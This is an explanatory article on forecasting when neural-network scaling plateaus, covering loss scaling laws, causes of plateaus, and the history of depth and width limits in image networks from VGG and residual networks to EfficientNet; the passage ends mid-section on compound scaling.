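# Forecasting when neural network scaling will saturate, from the record of past architectures

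## What it means for a scaling axis to saturate

A neural network is a computer program with a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts them at random, runs the network on batches of examples, and after each batch shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the answers better. For more than a decade, much of the improvement in neural networks has come from scaling, which means enlarging some part of this process and keeping the rest the same. But enlarging one part tends to bring smaller and smaller gains, and in several well-known cases the gains stopped altogether until somebody changed the design.

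### The axes and the loss

A network's parameters sit in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result to the next. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the length of the list that each layer produces. Depth and width largely determine the number of parameters, which researchers call model size and write N. Data, written D, is the amount of training material, counted in images for an image network and in tokens (words or pieces of words) for a language model. Compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes.

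Compute differs from the other axes because a developer who increases it must also decide how to use it. For language models, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) uses the approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With twice the compute, a developer can therefore train a network twice the size, or train the same network on twice as much text. The developer could also make a second pass over the same text, so *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) counts unique examples and total examples seen separately.

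A scaling axis is any one of these quantities, enlarged while the others stay constant. The axis saturates, or plateaus, when enlarging it further brings little or no gain.

Researchers usually measure the gain by the loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions on held-out data, which the network did not train on. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did. The penalty is 0 if the model was certain of the right token and 0.69 if it gave that token a probability of one half. A model that has learned nothing and gives equal probability to 32,000 possible tokens has a loss of 10.37. The loss is also called log-perplexity, because raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is still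 choosing among.

### A formula for the loss

Loss falls in a surprisingly regular way. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes it as a power law: on a chart with logarithmic scales, loss against model size, data or compute is a straight line. The line cannot stay straight forever if some loss remains at any scale, so the usual formula adds a constant. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters:

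L = L0 + A/N^a + B/D^b

L0 is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have. It is above zero for text because the next word is not always predictable. The size term, A/N^a, is the extra loss that a perfectly trained network has because its N parameters cannot fully represent the ideal predictor. The data term, B/D^b, is the further loss from training on a finite sample for a finite number of steps. A and B set how large the two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. With an exponent of 1, each doubling of N or D halves its term. Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents near 0.3 for language models, so a doubling removes only about a fifth of the term.

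The constants hold only for one architecture, one kind of data and one training recipe. Bryant and Liu state this as a condition of any fit. Changing the design gives a new curve with new constants, so a later invention can lift a limit that looked solid on the old curve.

This example uses invented numbers to show how a plateau arises. Suppose the loss floor is 1.00, the size term starts at 0.40, the data term starts at 0.10, and both exponents are 1. The loss then depends on model size and data as follows.

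| Model size | Loss with the original data | Loss with twice the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| 2× | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| 4× | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| 8× | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| 16× | 1.125 | 1.075 |
| Unlimited | 1.10 | 1.05 |

The middle column shows the loss when only the network grows. Successive gains are 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.025, and the loss levels off towards 1.10, which looks like a limit. Doubling the data lowers this apparent limit to 1.05. Neither curve reaches the true minimum of 1.00.

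The same numbers show why the split of compute between size and data matters. Using sixteen times the compute entirely for size gives 1.125. Using it for eight times the size and twice the data gives 1.10, which a network trained on the original data could approach but never reach, however large it was. This is the best split for this budget, and a model trained with the best split for its budget is called compute-optimal.

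The formula makes two assumptions that may fail. The first is that the shortfalls add together, which rounds off the bend in the curve. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) derives a version in which only the larger shortfall counts. With the numbers above, that version gives 1.40, 1.20 and 1.10, then stays at 1.10. The curve exactly matches that of a network with unlimited data up to the third value, and then the gain drops to zero in a single step.

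A larger network can also do worse when data is scarce, which the formula rules out. Bryant and Liu trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits from 60,000 images, and the best achievable loss stopped improving at around 250,000 parameters and then rose. Their own formula adds a term for this overfitting, in which a network with too much capacity memorises its examples.

### Three causes of a plateau

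A flat curve looks much the same whatever flattened it, but what can be done about it depends on the cause.

In a training failure, the larger network could represent a better solution, but training does not find it. The formula has no term for this. The telltale sign is that the larger network does worse even on its training examples, although it could in principle copy the smaller network and let its extra layers pass their input through unchanged. A better training method or architecture can remove such a plateau with no extra data and hardly any extra compute.

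Milder failures distort measurements without stopping progress. Training usually shrinks parameter updates on a planned schedule, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that a schedule planned for a run more than 25 percent longer than the actual one leaves the model noticeably worse. They argue that Kaplan and colleagues, in an influential 2020 study, used one long schedule for every model and measured losses partway through, which made short runs look worse than they would have with schedules of the right length. They say this contributed to the study's advice to grow models much faster than data.

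A bottleneck is a plateau on one axis that occurs because another axis has become the limit, as in the table. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) describe how loss falls as a power law in one resource until the other runs short, then stalls at a level set by the scarce resource. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a network too small for its data capacity-limited, and one with too little data for its size data-limited. Increasing the scarce resource restores the gain, but more data may be hard to get.

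Developers can easily create bottlenecks by accident. Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same text. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) plotted performance against compute for this family and one other, and found that it levelled off somewhat at the high end. They suggest the shared text as one possible reason. When they adjusted for the imbalance between model size and training data, a single straight line fitted the results better.

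Plateaus are also easy to misread. Three groups of biologists trained networks on the gene activity of individual cells and reported that performance levelled off well short of their largest scales. They blamed a lack of variety in the data and concluded that scale was not the main way to improve performance. In *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation*, Sharipov, Mukhtarov and Molybog (2026) point out that adding data to a network that is too small would produce the same flat curve. Distinguishing the two explanations requires varying network size and data independently, which none of the three studies did. Sharipov and colleagues did this with 22 combinations, and the loss kept falling along both axes. Their fitted formula predicted the loss of four further runs to within 0.5 percent. Their largest network has 84 million parameters, while some of the disputed ones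 have billions, so it is plausible but unproven that the earlier plateaus came from networks too small for their data.

A floor is specific to a test. It is the error that would remain on that test with unlimited model size, data and compute. Majumdar splits the floor into two parts. One comes from information that exists but is missing from the input, such as a fact the model could look up, and supplying it lowers the floor. The other comes from questions with no determinate answer, such as which ending to a story is best, and cannot be reduced.

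Floors are hard to locate. Ignatov (2026), in *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, simulated curves with a floor of zero and fitted the standard formula to them. For some curve shapes, the fitted floor still made up as much as 98 percent of the error. In the typical fit to 117 published curves, the floor made up 96 percent of the error, a share that a floor of zero could also have produced. A fitted floor is therefore weak evidence that a floor is near. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, report that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, lists the unknown floor among the problems with setting agreed limits on perplexity.

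### Plateaus over time and plateaus on benchmarks

Progress per year can slow without a scaling axis saturating, because it depends both on how much gain the axis still offers and on how fast developers move along it. Most public talk of AI "hitting a wall" is about progress per year, and reflects the impression that this year's models are little better than last year's. Whitfill and colleagues model the length of software task that AI agents can complete, and in their model, if compute grows half as fast, that length also grows half as fast. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, this slowdown delays the arrival of agents that complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033, even though the compute axis never saturates in the model.

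Successive releases also don't always move up a scaling axis. OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), but GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks. OpenAI had focused on post-training, the training that follows the first stage of learning to predict text. Plotting the two models' performance on those tasks against compute would misleadingly suggest that more compute makes models worse.

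A temporary slowdown can also easily be mistaken for saturation. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 models, all tested on the same held-out code after pretraining. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. An observer in 2025 could reasonably have called the slow stretch a plateau. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, cites the series as evidence against a plateau, and the recent figures do show loss still falling over time. They do not show which scaling axis, if any, was responsible, because the chart plots loss by date, and better data or a better design could also have lowered it.

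Accuracy on a benchmark is the share of a fixed set of test questions that a model answers correctly. It cannot pass 100 percent, so it eventually plateaus on every successful benchmark. It can also stay flat while the loss falls. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 60 percent will normally choose it. Raising that probability to 95 percent cuts the loss on that question from 0.51 to 0.05 but leaves the accuracy unchanged.

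Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models score near the maximum and statistical noise hides any difference between them. If the scores bunch together well below the maximum, they call it stagnation, which a better kind of model may end. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 showed high or very high saturation on their index, which measures only the bunching. Majumdar applied the index to different kinds of task and found that the bunched mathematics benchmarks had near-perfect top scores, while most writing benchmarks were bunched far lower. That fits the idea that taste and ambiguity limit writing scores, though the bunching could also come from a weakness that current models share.

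### The forecasting question

Suppose researchers have measured the loss at every scale up to S on some axis. They can't forecast how much lower it will be at 10S without specifying how the other axes change. In the earlier invented example, let S be four times the original size, where the loss is 1.20. At 10S the loss is 1.11 if the amount of data stays fixed and 1.02 if it also grows tenfold. Extending the straight line through the last two points on logarithmic scales ignores both the floor and the data. It gives a loss of 0.92, which is impossible because it is below the floor.

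An early signal has to come from runs no larger than S. In the example, doubling the network at the original size gains 0.20 and doubling the data gains 0.05. At four times the size, each gains 0.05. Beyond that size, doubling the data helps more, so anyone who tested both at each step would notice the crossover well before the size curve went flat. If Majumdar's sharper version is right, this test gives no warning, because extra data doesn't help until data becomes the limit. The remedy is to train on less data until data is the limit, measure how the loss depends on the amount of data there, and extrapolate to larger datasets.

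To count as correct, a signal must also have been absent in the cases where gains continued. Plateau warnings are easy to make because absolute gains shrink from the first doubling under every power law. The fair test is to predict runs left out of the fit, as Bryant and Liu do when they forecast roughly the most expensive tenth of their runs from the cheaper ones. The signal should also identify the cause. A forecaster who saw the middle column of the table and predicted a plateau at 1.10 would be right about the curve, but if he called it a floor, he would advise his employer to stop spending when it should buy more data.

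## Depth in image networks, 2014 to 2016

Between 2014 and 2016, image recognition researchers twice hit a limit on network depth and got past it both times. They published enough training and test errors for us to tell what caused each limit and what a forecaster could have seen beforehand.

### The belief in depth and the 19-layer limit

The networks in this section are convolutional, which means each layer slides small filters across the image. The number of filters is the layer's width. Most comparisons used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with about 1.28 million images for training and 50,000 for validation. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's first guess is wrong. Top-5 error is the share for which the right label is not among its five best guesses. ImageNet errors below are top-1 unless marked otherwise.

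By 2014 there was good evidence that depth helped image networks. Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet had risen from about 84 to about 95 percent within a few years, and Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015) judged in *Highway Networks* that depth had played perhaps the most important role. In theory, too, deep networks can represent certain functions exponentially more efficiently than shallow ones.

Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, tested depth directly. They kept the general design fixed, used filters of only 3 by 3 pixels, and built networks of 11, 13, 16 and 19 layers, known as VGG after their research group at Oxford. In the simplest training set-up, the errors were 29.6, 28.7, 27.0 and 27.3 percent. When they also rescaled the training images at random, the error was 25.6 percent with 16 layers and 25.5 percent with 19.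 They concluded that the error saturates at 19 layers, but added that "even deeper models might be beneficial for larger datasets", which amounts to guessing that data was the bottleneck. *The Effective Depth Paradox* (2026) reports the same flattening on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Going from 16 to 19 layers in a VGG-style network gained 0.3 points for 29 percent more compute.

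VGG's error rates showed no sign that gains from depth would saturate. Error fell by 0.9 points from 11 to 13 layers and by 1.7 points from 13 to 16, so anyone extrapolating from those three networks would have predicted further gains. There was a hint of trouble in training, where poor starting weights could stall learning in the deeper networks. Simonyan and Zisserman first avoided this by training the 11-layer network and copying seven of its layers into the deeper ones, but they later found that a better random initialization solved the problem without copying.

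### Training error that rises with depth

Kaiming He and Jian Sun at Microsoft Research were looking for the most accurate network for a fixed amount of compute. They made networks deeper and thinner until accuracy stopped improving, which could have happened because the layers had become too thin or because depth itself was harmful. In *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost* (2014), they tested this by removing the limit on compute and adding identical layers to a network with nine convolutional layers.

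| Layers added | Top-1 error (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 34.5 |
| 2 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 33.9 |
| 6 | 34.0 |
| 8 | 34.2 |

As networks got deeper, their test error stopped falling and then rose, although no layer had become narrower. Training error was clearly higher too, which ruled out overfitting, because an overfitted network does well on its training examples. Researchers now call this rise in training error "degradation".

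Srivastava and colleagues trained plain networks of 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The networks with 10 and 20 layers fitted the training data almost perfectly, while those with 50 and 100 did much worse. To check that bad settings were not the cause, the researchers searched at random for good learning rates and other settings, in 40 runs and later in 100.

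Vanishing gradients seemed the obvious reason that very deep networks were hard to train. Training computes the gradient, which is how the loss responds to each parameter, by working backwards from the last layer to the first, and each layer multiplies the signal by some factor. If every layer shrinks the signal to 80 percent of its size, about a thousandth is left after 30 layers and the early layers hardly learn. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), by He, Sun and two colleagues, derived starting parameter values that keep the signal at a steady size. A 30-layer network that had stalled completely under an older scheme could now be trained, but its error was 38.56 percent, against 33.82 percent for a 14-layer network.

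"Delving Deep into Rectifiers" (2015) used training error to forecast whether more depth would help. Adding 3 to 9 layers to a 22-layer network made both training and test error worse over the first 20 passes through the training data, out of about 80 in a full run. The runs stopped there for lack of time, and the paper describes the evidence as not solid. The next network was wider instead of deeper, and it improved on the narrower one, whereas 22 layers had done about as well as 19.

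"Delving Deep into Rectifiers" (2015) conjectured that adding more layers to its image networks might make them less accurate. This was a forecast, because the researchers made it before the result was in and acted on it by not going deeper. Their evidence took about a quarter of a full training run to collect. Cases that needed less compute also supported the forecast, including speech recognition networks that got worse beyond eight hidden layers. But the researchers had to start training the deeper networks to see the signal, so the forecast was not based only on networks below the plateau. It also held only for the architecture they had. The paper suggested that either the task was not complex enough or they were adding depth in the wrong way. Before the end of the year, "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" showed that the problem was how they had added depth.

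### Residual connections

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) began *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* by arguing that the best possible deeper network must do at least as well on the training set as the best shallower one. For example, a 34-layer network can be built from a trained 18-layer one by copying its layers and setting the 16 extra layers to pass their input through unchanged. An ordinary layer does this if each of its 3-by-3 filters has a 1 in the centre for its own channel and 0 everywhere else. The two networks make the same predictions, so they have the same training error. If training produces a 34-layer network with higher training error, it has failed to find a solution that the network can represent.

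The argument applies only to training error. A deeper network can still do worse on new images by overfitting, so a rise in test error alone doesn't prove a problem with training.

He and colleagues then ran the comparison on ImageNet, with plain networks and with versions that had one change.

| Layers | Plain network, error (%) | Residual network, error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94 | 27.88 |
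| 34 | 28.54 | 25.03 |

The plain 34-layer network had higher training error than the 18-layer one throughout training. Tripling the number of training steps did not remove the problem.

"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" (2015) argues that vanishing gradients are unlikely to explain why its plain 34-layer network had higher training error than its plain 18-layer one. Both networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard spread and so kept the forward signal from dying out. The backward gradients were also found to be of healthy size. The 34-layer network still reached a respectable accuracy, which it could hardly have done if its early layers had not been learning. The paper conjectures that deep plain networks learn at an exponentially slow rate, and leaves the reason to future work.

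The change was the residual connection. Instead of asking a small group of layers to compute the desired output H(x) from its input x, they added x to whatever the layers produce:

y = F(x) + x

The layers now only have to learn the correction F(x) = H(x) − x. If a block should pass its input through unchanged, training only has to push F towards zero, which is much easier than getting several layers to reproduce the input exactly. Adding x needs no extra parameters and almost no compute, so the two columns of the table compare networks with the same number of parameters and almost the same compute. At 18 layers the two are equally accurate, which fits the idea that plain networks of that depth could still be trained well.

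With residual connections, adding layers reduced error again, to 22.85 percent at 50 layers, 21.75 at 101 and 21.43 at 152. The 152-layer network needed 11.3 billion operations per image, against 19.6 billion for the 19-layer VGG. A combination of residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet competition. VGG's depth limit was thus a training failure, and Simonyan and Zisserman's suggestion of larger datasets was wrong, or at least unnecessary, since the 152-layer network trained on the same photographs.

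Highway networks had partly solved this problem a few months earlier. A learned gate T between 0 and 1 mixes a layer's output with its input, as H(x)·T + x·(1 − T), an idea taken from the LSTM, a recurrent network. Srivastava and colleagues started the gates nearly closed, so that a new network mostly copied its input forward. Their 100-layer highway network reached a training loss more than 100 times lower than a plain network of similar size. This removed the degradation, but highway networks of 50 and 100 layers only matched those of 10 and 20 on these easy digits. He and colleagues noted that nobody had shown accuracy gains from highway networks of over 100 layers.

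Researchers have continued to debate why the plain networks fail. In *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability*, Yu and Tomasi (2019) simplified both kinds of network so that adding 1 to certain weights turns a residual network into a plain one that computes the same function. Going from 20 to 44 layers raised the test error of the simplified plain networks from 12.6 to 22.1 percent, but that of the simplified residual networks only from 11.3 to 11.8 percent. Since both kinds can represent the same functions, the difference must come from their initial weights and the course of training.

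*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) attributes the poor training of deep plain networks to gradients that keep their size but become close to random noise. It found that a plain network with specially chosen starting weights performs comparably to a residual one. *Transforming Rank* (2026) argues that gradients lose rank with depth, meaning that they come to point in only a few independent directions, and that adding a layer's input to its output restores the rank. Either account would explain how He and colleagues could find gradients of normal size in a network that trained badly. The dispute has not stopped people from using residual connections. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) describes them as a core design principle in convolutional networks and in Transformers, the design behind current language models.

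The copying argument was more useful for forecasting than the mechanism. Anyone who had the training errors in 2014 could have concluded that the limit did not come from the task or the data, and that a better way of training deep networks should remove it. They could not have predicted when someone would find one.

### The 1,202-layer network

He and colleagues went on to test how far residual networks could go, using CIFAR-10.

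| Layers | Parameters (millions) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 | 8.75 |
| 32 | 0.46 | 7.51 |
| 44 | 0.66 | 7.17 |
| 56 | 0.85 | 6.97 |
| 110 | 1.7 | 6.43 |
| 1,202 | 19.4 | 7.93 |

The 1,202-layer network trained without difficulty and reached a training error below 0.1 percent. It still did worse on new pictures than the 110-layer network, whose training error was similar. This was not degradation in the sense of the copying argument, which concerns training error. Kaiming He and colleagues attributed the gap to overfitting, which would make data the bottleneck. The network had 19.4 million parameters for 50,000 training images, or almost 400 per image. They had also not used strong regularisation, meaning methods that hinder memorisation, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training.

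The gap between training and test error was a reason to expect little from more depth, and it was visible before anyone trained 1,202 layers. At 110 layers the training error was already close to zero, so the gap made up almost all of the 6.43 percent test error. More capacity could not usefully lower the training error, so any further gain had to come from better generalisation. Neither the gap nor the test errors, which were still falling from 20 to 110 layers, gave any reason to expect a rise. He and colleagues tested nothing between 110 and 1,202 layers, so their figures do not show at what depth the test error began to rise.

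The rise in error was smaller than the famous figure suggests. In *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016) retrained the same 1,202-layer network on their own schedule and got 6.67 percent, against 6.41 for their 110-layer network. Most of the original gap between 6.43 and 7.93 had therefore come from details of the training run, and performance seemed closer to levelling off with depth than to collapsing.

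### Two ways past it

Huang and colleagues designed stochastic depth to make a network short during training and deep in use. For each small batch of training images, the method skips a random set of residual blocks, passing their input through unchanged. The chance of keeping a block falls linearly from 100 percent at the start of the network to 50 percent at the end, because later layers depend on the simple features that early layers extract. A network with 54 blocks trains with about 40 on average, which saves a quarter of the training time. After training, the network uses every block and scales each block's output by the probability that it was kept during training.

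With this method, the 110-layer network reached an error of 5.25 percent and the 1,202-layer network 4.91 percent. Huang and colleagues gave two reasons for the improvement. The first is that shorter networks pass stronger gradients to the early layers, which they confirmed by measuring the gradients. The second is that each batch trains a different sub-network, so the result resembles an average over many networks of different depths, which helps prevent overfitting.

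Stochastic depth did not improve results on ImageNet. After equally long training, a 152-layer network had 21.98 percent error with it and 21.78 percent without it. Huang and colleagues suggested that a dataset this large and complicated might need far more capacity than a 152-layer network has, and quoted a reviewer who thought that ImageNet models were "still in a different regime from those of CIFAR". This result is what one would expect if overfitting was what kept deeper networks from doing better on CIFAR-10.

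He and three colleagues found another remedy in the same month, and it complicates the overfitting story. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), He, Zhang and colleagues looked at what happens when residual blocks pile up. If nothing but addition lies on the shortcut path, the signal x at a deep layer L is the signal at any earlier layer l plus a sum of corrections:

x_L = x_l + F_l + F_(l+1) + … + F_(L−1)

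The gradient then has a part that travels straight back from layer L to layer l without passing through any weights. Anything that multiplies the shortcut interferes with this path. Halving the signal at each of 54 blocks, for example, leaves one part in 18 quadrillion, and networks with a halved shortcut either failed to train or did much worse. Small learned layers on the shortcuts also hurt performance. As in the copying argument, these layers could have learned to pass the signal through unchanged, but the training error rose and the test error went from 6.61 to 12.22 percent.

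The original residual network had a flaw of this kind. After each addition it applied a function that sets negative numbers to zero, which does little harm over 100 layers but much more over 1,000. Kaiming He and colleagues moved that function and the batch normalisation into the branch, ahead of the weights, and called the result pre-activation. The next table compares the two remedies on CIFAR-10.

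| Network | Shallower version, error (%) | Version with over 1,000 layers, error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, He and colleagues, 2015 | 6.43 (110 layers) | 7.93 (1,202 layers) |
| Original, rerun by Huang and colleagues | 6.41 (110) | 6.67 (1,202) |
| With stochastic depth | 5.25 (110) | 4.91 (1,202) |
| Original, He and colleagues, 2016 | 5.93 (164) | 7.61 (1,001) |
| With pre-activation | 5.46 (164) | 4.92 (1,001) |

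With pre-activation, extra depth lowered test error instead of raising it, without new data or parameters. This was partly because training became easier, as the original 1,001-layer network's training error fell very slowly at first, while the new network's fell quickly. Pre-activation also had a regularising effect, since at 164 layers the new design ended with a slightly higher training loss but a lower test error. The limit above 110 layers was therefore probably due to both overfitting and a milder training failure, which was hard to see because the final training error was so low.

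The same thing happened on ImageNet at a smaller depth. A 200-layer network of the original design had a lower training error than the 152-layer one but a higher test error, 21.8 against 21.3 percent. With pre-activation, the 200-layer network had the lower test error, 20.7 against 21.1 percent. The gains from depth may not continue steadily, though. *Learning Strict Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2018) tested pre-activation networks of 100 to 300 layers on CIFAR-10 and reported errors of 5.66 percent at 200 layers and 5.96 percent at 254. That difference is less than twice the spread He and colleagues had measured between repeated runs of one 110-layer network, so it is weak evidence that error starts to rise again with depth.

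From the gap between training and test error, a forecaster could have correctly inferred that more depth would bring little further improvement under the 2015 recipe. Extending that conclusion to depth in general would have been a mistake, because two changes to the recipe within four months made networks of over 1,000 layers perform better than shallower ones.

### What happens when a layer is deleted

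Residual networks also made it possible to measure the effect of removing a single layer, because the shortcut around that layer remains and the rest of the network can still work. In a plain network each layer feeds only the next, so removing one breaks everything after it.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single layers from trained networks. A 15-layer VGG network did no better than random guessing after losing any one layer. Removing single blocks from a 110-layer residual network had no noticeable effect, except for a modest one at the few blocks that shrink the image. The error rose gradually as they deleted or reordered more blocks.

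"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" (2016) explains why deleting one block from a trained residual network usually has little effect on its accuracy. Each block offers two routes, through its layers or around them, so a network with three blocks contains eight paths and one with 54 blocks contains 2^54. Deleting a block removes half of the paths and leaves the others intact, much like removing some members from a group of networks that vote on the answer.

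They then measured how much gradient each path carries. The amount falls exponentially with the number of blocks on the path, so nearly all the gradient comes from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, or 10 to 34 layers in a 110-layer network, although most paths run through 19 to 35 blocks. To check this, they trained a network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch, so that training used only short paths. Its error was 5.96 percent, not significantly different from the full network's 6.10 percent. They concluded that residual networks avoid vanishing gradients by using short paths, not by carrying the gradient through their whole depth. *Transforming Rank* also finds that short paths dominate the influence of the input on the output.

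So the effective depth, the number of layers that contribute substantially, may have grown far less than the layer count. The range of 10 to 34 layers is close to the depths at which plain networks had stopped improving. That may be a coincidence, but if not, it would mean that residual connections worked around the old limit without removing it.

*Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016) offers an alternative to the committee picture. In this reading, an early layer produces a rough estimate and the following layers refine it. Removing one layer then does little harm because each makes only a small correction to the same estimate. Veit and colleagues' own results are also consistent with the layers mattering together. With ten of the 54 blocks removed, the error was around 20 percent, more than three times that of the intact network, and with 20 removed,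 performance dropped severely.

Before residual networks existed, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber tried a version of the test in *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015), closing the gates of one layer at a time in 50-layer highway networks. On the handwritten digits, closing any one of about 60 percent of the layers made almost no difference. On CIFAR-100, a harder picture set with 100 categories, closing any one of the first 40 or so did noticeable harm. This agrees with the earlier results on the digits, where networks with 50 and 100 layers had done no better than those with 10 and 20.

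The deletion test does poorly as a forecast for residual networks. It would have shown that the 110-layer network had many layers it could do without, yet networks about ten times as deep had lower error. The gains were small, at 0.34 percentage points for stochastic depth between 110 and 1,202 layers and 0.54 for pre-activation between 164 and 1,001. The test correctly indicated that returns to depth had become poor, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from it that they had ended. By then other researchers were building wide residual networks, which put the extra parameters into width.

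The results of the deletion test also depend on how the network was trained. Stochastic depth makes networks more tolerant of missing layers, and *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* (2025) uses this tolerance to skip layers after deployment. A developer who ran the test on a network trained with stochastic depth would find more layers that appear idle than in one trained without it, even though the method had made depth more useful.

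## Width and combined scaling in image networks, 2016 to 2021

By 2016, residual connections let researchers train networks of over a thousand layers, but Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, estimated that each further fraction of a percent in accuracy required nearly doubling the number of layers. They widened the layers instead, and over the next five years other researchers worked out how to scale several dimensions, such as depth and width, together. Most of the limits they met came from an imbalance between dimensions, and the low-compute experiments they used to find the right balance often led them to favor the wrong one.

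### Wide residual networks

The first residual networks for CIFAR-10 had only 16 filters per layer in the first group of layers. Zagoruyko and Komodakis multiplied the number of filters by a widening factor k. They named their networks by depth and width, so WRN-28-10 has 28 layers and is ten times as wide as the original design. Doubling the layers doubles the parameters, but doubling the width quadruples them, because each layer then has twice as many filters and each filter has twice as many input channels.

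Wide networks were more accurate than deep ones with a similar number of parameters. WRN-16-8, with 11.0 million parameters, had an error of 4.27 percent on CIFAR-10. The 1,001-layer pre-activation network, with 10.2 million, had an error of 4.92 percent, or 4.64 percent with smaller training batches. On CIFAR-100, WRN-16-8 had an error of 20.43 percent and the 1,001-layer network 22.71 percent. Wide networks also trained faster, because a graphics processor can do the work within one layer in parallel but has to finish that layer before it starts the next. WRN-40-4 was about as accurate as the 1,001-layer network and trained eight times as fast.

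Zagoruyko and Komodakis blamed the weakness of thin, deep networks on "diminishing feature reuse". The shortcut that makes a deep network trainable also lets the gradient bypass any block, so nothing forces that block to learn. Either only a few blocks learn anything useful, or many blocks each contribute very little. Zagoruyko and Komodakis took the success of stochastic depth as proof of this, but the evidence is weak because that method also reduces overfitting.

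To find the best balance of depth and width, they trained networks of 16 to 40 layers with widening factors up to 12. The table gives the networks' test errors on CIFAR-10 in percent. They prepared the images differently for these runs, so the errors are a little higher than those above.

| Layers | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 10 | k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | | | | 4.81 | 4.56 | |
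| 22 | | | | 4.38 | 4.44 | |
| 28 | | | | | 4.17 | 4.33 |
| 40 | 6.85 | 5.33 | 4.97 | 4.66 | | |

Adding depth or width eventually stopped reducing the error. With the widening factor k at 8, going from 16 to 22 layers lowered the error, but the 40-layer network did worse than the 22-layer one despite having twice the parameters. At 28 layers, raising k from 10 to 12 increased the error from 4.17 to 4.33 percent. These reversals are small (0.16 points is 16 of the 10,000 test images), so any one of them could be chance.

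A forecaster who looked only at the bottom row would have missed that 40 layers had become too many for the wider networks. Each doubling of width at 40 layers still lowered the error, by 1.52, 0.36 and 0.31 points.

Zagoruyko and Komodakis concluded that both depth and width help until the network has so many parameters that it needs stronger regularisation. Their other results support this. With dropout, WRN-40-10 was again slightly better than the smaller WRN-28-10, with errors of 3.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and 18.3 percent on CIFAR-100 against 3.89 and 18.85, though they ran it only once. It had 56 million parameters, or more than 1,100 per training image. On ImageNet, which has about 25 times as many images, they found no limit. Widening an 18-layer network by factors of 1.5, 2 and 3 cut its top-1 error from 30.4 to 27.1, 25.6 and 24.1 percent, and even the widest had only about 80 parameters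 per image. The limit on CIFAR-10 was therefore probably due to a shortage of training data.

### Compound scaling

Image networks can also be scaled in resolution, the number of pixels along each side of the input image. In *EfficientNet*, Tan and Le (2019) studied how resolution interacts with depth and width. They used an automated search to find a small, efficient network, EfficientNet-B0, with 5.3 million parameters and 0.39 billion operations per image. Increasing any one of the three axes alone raised top-1 accuracy on ImageNet quickly at first, but accuracy then levelled off at around 80 percent. The next table compares four ways of using roughly the same compute.

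| Change to EfficientNet-B0 | Operations (billions) | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 77.3 |
| 4× depth | 1.8 | 79.0 |
| 2× width | 1.8 | 78.9 |
| 2× resolution | 1.9 | 79.1 |
| 1.4× depth, 1.2× width, 1.3× resolution | 1.8 | 81.1 |

Slightly increasing depth, width and resolution together gained 3.8 points of accuracy, about twice as much as enlarging only one of them. Tan and Le's explanation is that a larger image needs more layers, so that each unit near the end of the network still covers the same part of the scene, and more channels, to capture the finer patterns in the extra pixels.

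Tan and Le (2019) widened networks that started from different depths and resolutions. At the original depth and resolution, accuracy soon stopped rising. Widening a deeper network with larger input images gave much better accuracy for the same compute. So width had looked saturated because depth and resolution limited the gains from widening.

Their remedy, compound scaling, ties the three axes to a single number φ:

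depth × 1.2^φ, width × 1.1^φ, resolution × 1.15^φ

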